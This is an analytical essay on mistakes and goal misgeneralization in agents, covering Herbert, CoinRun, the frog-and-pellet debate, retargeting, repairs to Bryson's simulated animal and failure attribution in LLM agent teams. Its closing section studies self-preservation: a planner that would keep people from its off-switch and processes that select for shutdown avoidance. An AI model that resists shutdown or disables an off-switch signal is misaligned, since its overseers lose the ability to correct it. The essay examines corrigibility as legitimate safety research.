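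The distinction is clearest in an agent that plans with separate models of the world and of reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that improving such an agent's world model should make the agent more capable, but could worsen goal misgeneralization if the reward model is wrong. Herbert has no reward model to hold fixed while the rest of it improves. Faster fingers would help it collect more full cans as well as more empty ones.

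Even in agents with explicit targets, mistakes about ability can be hard to separate from mistakes about what to pursue. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. An agent that misjudges its own abilities can choose a bad target as a result, so correcting the estimate reduces both kinds of failure.

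### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers have had a similar argument about frogs. A frog catches flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things, and it will also snap at a lead pellet thrown past it. The frog has made a mistake if the brain signal that triggers the snap is about flies, but not if the signal is about small, dark, moving things, because the pellet is one.

Ruth Millikan starts from the parts of the frog that use the signal. The snap and the swallowing that follows helped the frog's ancestors survive only when the thing they caught was food. She concludes that the signal is about food, so snapping at a pellet is a mistake. Karen Neander started from the mechanism that produces the signal. Natural selection favoured this mechanism because responding to small, dark, moving things helped to feed the frog. For Neander, the signal is therefore about such things, so a healthy frog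 that snaps at a pellet represents it correctly, while a damaged frog that snapped at something large and pale would misrepresent it.

Fodor denied that natural selection could settle what the frog's signal is about. Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small, dark, moving things were flies, so a mechanism for catching one also caught the other. Fodor looked instead at which response depends on which. Frogs that stopped responding to small dark things would stop snapping at flies, but if they stopped responding to flies because flies had become large and white, they would still snap at pellets. He concluded that the signal is about small dark things, which is close to Neander's answer but for a different reason.

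The CoinRun levels were like a pond with only flies in it. We know much more about the agent's history than about the frog's, including exactly what earned the reward, but this doesn't settle the argument. Someone who reasons like Millikan can say that the training was for getting coins, because only coins produced reward, and someone who reasons like Neander can reply that the network got those coins by responding to the layout of the level and moving right.

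In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a useful way to separate the two points, arguing that goal-directed actions start and stop in response to markers for a goal, not the goal itself. A small, dark, moving thing is a marker for food, and a broken beam was a marker for a can. The frog can detect the marker perfectly and still make a mistake, because it should snap when there is food and not at other times. This leaves open what the signal is about. Explaining mistakes may not require settling that, but it does require explaining what makes food the goal.

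### Mistaken by whose standard?

The frog has no designer, so we have to measure its mistakes against something else. Millikan and Neander both used the history of natural selection. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, use how an organism maintains itself now. On their view, the heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on its pumping and the heart depends on the rest of the body. A heart that pumps too slowly is therefore failing, whatever its evolutionary history.

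| Case | Designer's or trainer's intention | Selection history | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frog snaps at a pellet | Does not apply | A mistake for Millikan but not for Neander | A mistake, since pellets don't nourish it |
| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | A mistake | Depends on what training selected for | Does not apply |
| Herbert takes a full can | A mistake | Does not apply, unless debugging counts as selection | Does not apply |

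A single snap at a pellet hardly threatens a frog's survival, so self-maintenance may seem too coarse a standard for individual actions. Barandiaran and Rama reply that behaviour also maintains itself, since repeating an action strengthens a habit, which then makes the action more likely. By this standard alone, any stubborn habit would count as a success, and they say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. They think that standards for behaviour arise only when many habits depend on one another, so that one of them can harm the rest.

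Barandiaran and Rama's main example resembles the mouse that goes to the old corner. An infant who has found a toy in one place several times watches somebody hide it in another, but still reaches for the first place. They explain this as poor coordination between the infant's goals and learned ways of moving, so they don't need to posit a stored goal with the wrong content.

They also set three minimal requirements for goal-directed behaviour. It must begin in relation to a goal, adjust to disturbances, and end in a way that reflects success or failure. Herbert's arm met the second requirement, since it rose over a can of any height and hopped along tables of different heights. But it would probably fail the third, because HOME pulled the arm back in the same way whether the hand had caught something or got stuck. It would also fail the broader standard of self-maintenance, because nothing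 that kept Herbert running depended on the cans.

Oderberg concludes in *What is Life* that an artefact's purposes come entirely from the people who make and use it, so a computer that appears to act for itself is really acting for us. If that is right, Herbert can make mistakes only by our standards. This fits the definitions of goal misgeneralization, which compare behaviour with a goal that somebody intended. By those definitions, a frog that eats pellets isn't misgeneralizing, because nobody intended a goal for it.

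The designer's intention isn't always a fixed standard, however. Connell first built HOME as a protective behaviour, to make the arm give up when it was stuck. He later used it to bring cans back, after noticing that the arm's pause while its fingers closed would trigger it anyway. When the arm gets stuck on its way to a can and comes back empty, HOME has served its original purpose but not the later one.

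## How can the agent be corrected if there is no goal to edit?

When an agent stores its goal separately, an engineer can replace the goal and keep the machinery that pursues it. To send a planner to the window instead of the door, the engineer only has to change its goal sentence, which requires knowing where the sentence is and how to write the new one. The change is unlikely to break much else, because the planner's list of actions and their effects stays true whichever goal it has.

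Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed doing the same to trained AI systems and called the idea "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that a system learns an internal concept of whatever its trainers want it to aim at, such as what the user intends. It also assumes that the system develops a general-purpose search, which can look for ways to reach many different goals. An engineer with good enough tools would find both and set the search to pursue the concept.

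This retargeting would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system ends up pursuing something other than the goal its trainers specified, but it wouldn't help anyone choose the right goal. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Engineers would probably also have to build the target from the system's own concepts and repeat the retargeting during training. A later post, *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, argues that the necessary concepts might exist but be very fuzzy.

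### Shortcuts that suit only one goal

In the comments on Wentworth's post, several readers doubted the second assumption. One pointed out that a system that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it needs rules of thumb to decide which plans to consider. If it considers ten plans and all of them lead to the door, telling it to prefer the window won't change where it goes.

The argument then turned to A* search, a standard method for finding routes. For each place n that it might visit next, A* calculates

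f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the length of the route so far and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. It explores the place with the lowest total first. Suppose an engineer changes the goal from the door to the window but leaves h as an estimate of the distance to the door. The search will keep exploring places near the door first. It may reach the window eventually, but slowly and perhaps by a poor route.

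Wentworth replied that a program can generate such estimates for itself. For example, if it ignores the walls of a maze, the straight-line distance to the goal is a usable estimate, and the same rule works for any goal in any maze. Another reader responded with the example of the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with specialised shortcuts for winning. If someone wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible instead, its methods for judging who is winning and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help.

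Whether retargeting works will depend on the system, because some systems have a general-purpose search and others don't. The maze network that Mini and colleagues edited falls in between. They could redirect it by changing one number, but less reliably to places far from its usual route. Herbert, the can-collecting robot, has no general-purpose search. Wentworth suggests that systems without one might not be very dangerous. That may be true, but their owners will still sometimes need to correct them.

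### Five ways to save a full can

Suppose Herbert's owner wants it to stop taking full cans. The table lists five possible remedies, inferred from the robot's design rather than taken from reported repairs. The fourth assumes a version of Herbert with a learned controller.

| What the engineer changes | What the engineer must know first | What may break |
|---|---|---|
| A component: a new behaviour opens the hand when the load is too heavy | How the arm's motors register the weight of an empty can | Herbert may pick up and drop the same can all afternoon |
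| Arbitration: DEPOSIT, which puts cans down, overrides HOME, which pulls the arm back, when the load is heavy | How the two behaviours are wired and when each gives up control | An arm caught on a lamp may register a heavy load and put down an empty can |
| The environment: people keep their drinks on a high shelf | Which features of the office the robot relies on | A visitor may not know the rule |
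| The whole controller: engineers retrain it with full cans on the desks | Which situations separate the intended goal from the one it pursues | Any other skill that depends on the same weights |
| The design: a new layer stores the description "empty can" and checks objects against it | How to translate the description into something that the behaviours can use | The old behaviours may keep working towards the old outcome |

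Herbert keeps no record of its attempts. Under the first remedy, it would let go of a full can, but its scanner would then detect a can on the desk and the sequence could start again. A planner with the goal "hold an empty can" could exclude that can from later attempts. Herbert would need another component to remember the can or drive the robot away from it.

Changing the environment is easy to undo and leaves the robot as it was, which is an advantage if nobody understands its wiring. But someone has to maintain the new arrangement for as long as the robot is in use, and the fault will return as soon as they stop.

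Retraining is attractive because nobody has to find the faulty part, but the trainer has to supply cases where the intended goal and the actual one lead to different behaviour. A few such levels were enough in CoinRun, but the mazes needed more. Retraining can also change more than the trainer intended, because many skills may depend on the same weights. The stored statements in Ramsey, Stich and Garon's network shared weights in this way. An engineer would therefore have to retest Herbert's old skills, even those unrelated to full cans.

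An example from Joanna Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection* shows why adding or editing an explicit goal may not be enough. An agent has to pick up a blue block from among several stacks. At each step it follows the first of these rules that applies:

1. If you are holding a blue block, stop.
2. If you are holding a block, drop it.
3. If you are looking at a blue block, grasp the top block of its stack.
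4. If there is a blue block in view, look at it.

If a red block is on top of the blue one, the agent looks at the blue block, picks up the red one, drops it, picks up the blue one and stops. The first rule explicitly describes success. Suppose an engineer wants a red block instead and changes only that rule. With the red block still on top of the blue one, the agent picks it up and stops, so the repair seems to have worked. But if the blocks are in separate stacks, the agent picks up the blue block, drops it and picks it up again, because the other rules are still built for blue blocks.

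Corkill and colleagues' goal blackboard avoided this problem because a planner looked up which specialists could achieve each goal. Without such a link between goals and components, a new goal layer can detect that the agent is doing the wrong thing but can't correct it.

### Debug one layer before adding the next

Brooks tried to prevent faults from accumulating. His rule was to debug each layer thoroughly in the real world before adding another, and then to leave the finished layer unchanged. If a robot that has avoided obstacles for months starts hitting them on the day an engineer adds a new layer, the engineer can check that layer and its connections first.

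The rule works less well when a fault lies in how layers interact. When Allen got stuck in front of a wall with its target on the far side, the modules that calculated the pull of the target and the push of the wall were both working correctly. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, notes more generally that several controllers can together cause an accident even if none is faulty. Testing each part separately therefore can't replace testing the whole system.

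Testing every interaction soon becomes impractical. A tenth layer forms nine new pairs with the older layers, but it can combine with one or more of them in 511 ways (2⁹ − 1). Most of these combinations will never matter, but the engineer doesn't know in advance which ones will.

In *Intelligence by Design*, Bryson (2001) proposed that the engineer alternate between extending the agent's abilities and simplifying the whole agent, and put arbitration in one dedicated module. Simplifying gives up some of the protection of Brooks's rule, because it may disturb something that used to work, but it lets the engineer remove a complication before other parts come to depend on it.

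### Repairing a simulated animal

Bryson had already tested a design of this kind in Tyrrell's simulated environment, where an animal's score is the number of times it mates. Bryson compared it with Tyrrell's own best design, the improved free-flow hierarchy, in which every need influences every choice. Bryson's animal had a stricter, explicit hierarchy. At each step, the program checked a list of drives in order of priority, with fleeing above mating and mating above feeding. The first drive whose conditions held took control, and the program followed only one branch below it. Two drives, checking for predators and going home in the evening, had to pause after each turn so that less urgent ones could run.

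The first version only pursued, courted and mated. On average it lived for less than half a day but mated slightly more than twice, which was already better than Tyrrell's best version of Maes's network. Bryson then added the other behaviours one by one, testing each addition over about 800 simulated lives. The animal reached about 65 per cent of the rival's score.

Next, Bryson watched the animal step by step and found several faults that had local remedies:

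- It often froze when a feline predator was near, and the predator killed it. Bryson added a condition that prevented freezing near felines.
- It stayed under cover and explored too little, so Bryson reduced its preference for shelter.
- It then sometimes explored so far that it couldn't find its den at nightfall. A new rule sent it towards home whenever it was starting to lose its bearings.
- It ran into cliffs and harmless animals, especially while chasing mates. Bryson made the choice of direction take these into account.

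Repairing the second fault caused the third. The strong preference for shelter had also kept the animal close to home, although nobody had added it for that purpose. An engineer who changed the preference and tested only how much the animal explored would have missed the third fault.

Other problems couldn't be fixed locally because they were trade-offs between needs. The animal's senses were poor, and it often detected predators that weren't there. If it reacted to every sign of a predator, it kept breaking off from mating, but if it ignored too many signs, it died sooner and had fewer chances to mate. No single rule was wrong, so an observer couldn't tell from the animal's behavior which one to change.

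Bryson instead ran 4,400 trials with random values for six thresholds. Four controlled when the animal watched or fled from each of the two types of predator, one controlled how much it sought shelter, and one controlled how much it avoided dangerous places. A linear regression, which estimates a separate effect for each threshold, didn't help because the effects were neither linear nor independent. They might depend on one another because an animal that stays under cover can probably ignore a faint sign of a predator more safely than one in the open.

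This kind of dependence makes tuning laborious. With six thresholds and five possible values for each, an engineer who adjusts them one at a time has 30 settings to try, but there are 15,625 combinations (5⁶). Bryson retested the settings from the few most successful trials for another 800 lives each, because an animal can do well in one life by luck. The best settings raised the average score by 25 per cent. That alone would have taken the animal from about 65 to 81 per cent of the rival's score, so the other repairs must have helped about as much.

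The animal now beat its rival everywhere except in the third variant of the environment. Bryson read the simulator's code, found that mating and running used much less energy in that variant, and guessed that the animal was wasting time on grazing. Bryson therefore split the feeding behaviour into separate parts and made fleeing a faster version of cautious exploring. The table gives the final average number of matings per life and the results of a further test with scarce food.

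| Environment | Bryson | Tyrrell | Bryson, scarce food | Tyrrell, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1: altered visibility | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2: poorer navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3: altered movement and energy use | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With the original food supply, Bryson's animal won clearly in three environments. It lost clearly in the fourth, the third variant, and still lost there after Bryson had changed it with that variant in mind. Overall it averaged 8.51 to Tyrrell's 8.31, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With scarce food, Bryson's animal averaged 8.3 and Tyrrell's 6.1. This result is more convincing because Bryson had tuned the first animal over thousands of trials in the original environment and left Tyrrell's as written.

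The explicit hierarchy probably made the repairs easier. Bryson could attach the rule about felines to the one place where the animal decided to freeze. Bryson's animal had 26 thresholds, most set to one of four standard values, while Tyrrell's had 264 weights. The study is therefore good evidence that local repairs and a search over settings can correct an agent that has no central goal but whose priorities are explicitly ordered. It is weaker evidence about agents like Copycat, whose tendencies are spread over many small probabilities.

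The search also depended on a goal that none of the animal's rules specified, which was to mate as often as possible over a lifetime. Bryson's software counted the matings, and without that count there would have been no way to choose among the 4,400 trials.

### Finding the component at fault

Bryson could find the freezing rule by watching the animal die, but in a team of language-model agents, a mistake may cause no visible trouble until dozens of steps later. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that MAST, a classification of 1,642 runs from seven kinds of team, distinguishes 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Misalignment failures may be hard to trace to one agent, because each agent may have acted reasonably on what it received.

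Most research on tracing failures uses a benchmark called Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe its target as the earliest decisive error:

i* = the smallest i such that correcting step i would have made the run succeed.

This definition excludes mistakes that another agent later corrected and steps that only passed on an earlier mistake. Suppose one agent misreads a price in step 4, another adds it to a total in step 9, and a third reports the total in step 12. Correcting any of the three steps might save the run, but only step 4 meets the definition.

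Liao and colleagues' method works backwards from the wrong result, follows how information passed between agents, and looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A language model then picks, from at most four suspect steps, the one whose correction would have saved the run. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network to recognise the decisive step from a language model's internal activations. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asks five strong models from OpenAI and Anthropic to identify that step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the benchmark's short, automatically generated runs and on its longer runs from a hand-designed team of agents.

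| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Earlier baseline: a model reads the whole log at once | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| Five strong models (Zheng and colleagues) | 57–67 | 43–52 | 57–82 | 25–39 |
| Tracing how errors spread (Liao and colleagues) | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Trained network (Jin and colleagues) | – | 45.4 | – | 33.3 |

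The first two rows come from Liao and colleagues. Small differences between the other rows mean little, because the researchers used different selections of runs. For example, Zheng and colleagues' scores on the long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so they probably tested 28 long runs, in which case a single run would change a score by 3.6 points. Still, the best methods usually find the right agent, but on long runs they miss the right step about two times out of three.

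Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' activations contained more information about the failing step than their answers did. Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14 per cent of the short runs, while a linear probe of its activations found it in 48 per cent. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled failures and could have picked up regularities in the benchmark. In a second, more persuasive experiment, the researchers took the parts of the model that attended most to failing steps and strengthened their influence on its answer, which raised its accuracy to 30 per cent.

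Jin and colleagues reached a much higher score, 91.4 per cent, on *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Its creators made each run by replaying the start of a successful one and then inserting a mistake, so the cause of every failure is known. Jin and colleagues had trained their network on other runs from the same benchmark. The inserted mistakes also seem easier to find, since a language model checking one step at a time scored 63.6 per cent there and only 32.0 per cent on the short runs of Who&When. The 91.4 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would find mistakes that agents make on their own.

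For natural failures, there may be no single right answer about which step caused the failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently annotated 289 failed runs and disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. If one expert thinks that a team should have searched the web first and another thinks that it was reasonable to start by writing code, they will blame different steps. The paper concludes that benchmarks with one correct answer make language models look worse at finding the failing step than they are.

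This is probably right, but the question can still be tested in principle. An engineer could correct each suspect step and rerun the team to see which corrections help. Each suspect step would need many reruns, because it may have several possible corrections and a team that makes random choices may succeed on one rerun and fail on the next. Testing a change to Copycat takes many runs for much the same reason.

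*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that complete logs, including what each agent received as well as what it wrote, improved the accuracy of tracing by up to 76.5 per cent. Tracing doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang et al. (2026) passed their tracing model's findings back to existing teams of agents, whose performance then improved by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent.

### Reaching for the switch

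If nobody can find the fault, the owner can still switch the agent off, provided the agent allows it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it goes along with whatever its creators consider a correction, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. For example, suppose a planner has the goal of being at the door, and its model of the world includes the fact that a robot without power can't move. Plans in which someone switches the robot off will fail to reach the goal, so the search will favour plans that keep people away from the switch, even if nobody gave the planner a goal of surviving.

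Allen can't reason this way. It has no state that represents being switched off and no means of predicting what would follow, so it has no reason to resist. Yet it moves away from anything that comes near, including a person reaching for a switch on its body. The repulsion in its avoidance layer varies with the inverse square of the distance, so a hand 0.5 metres away repels the robot sixteen times as strongly as one 2 metres away. This example only illustrates the design, and Brooks reports no such trouble. Allen's owner could also have stopped the separate computer that ran its modules, and the robot would have done nothing to prevent it.

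Allen will retreat equally from a person who comes to switch it off and one who approaches in the same way to dust it. This would show that it isn't trying to stay on, though an observer who saw only the chase might think it was. A planner protecting its goal would have no reason to avoid the person dusting, and it might also try to keep people away from the computer.

An engineer could correct Allen by adding a radio signal that blocks all commands to the wheels, and the avoidance layer would have no way to work around it. The engineer would only have to make sure the signal blocked every module that can drive the robot. A planning robot that could foresee the signal might look for a way to disable the receiver, so its designer would have to change its goal or how it weighs being switched off.

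Soares and colleagues ask a corrigible system to do more than tolerate the switch. It should also not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and it should preserve their ability to correct it in future. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. Allen can't deceive anyone and lacks the usual motive to resist correction, but it also has no tendency to help. If its radio receiver failed, it would neither repair the receiver nor report the failure.

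Agents can also come to avoid shutdown without representing it, if the process that shapes them favours those that stay on. Bryson's animal did not represent its own death, but the threshold search favoured settings that kept it alive long enough to mate. If Bryson had also removed every animal that came within reach of a simulated hand, the search would probably have favoured settings that kept animals away from hands.
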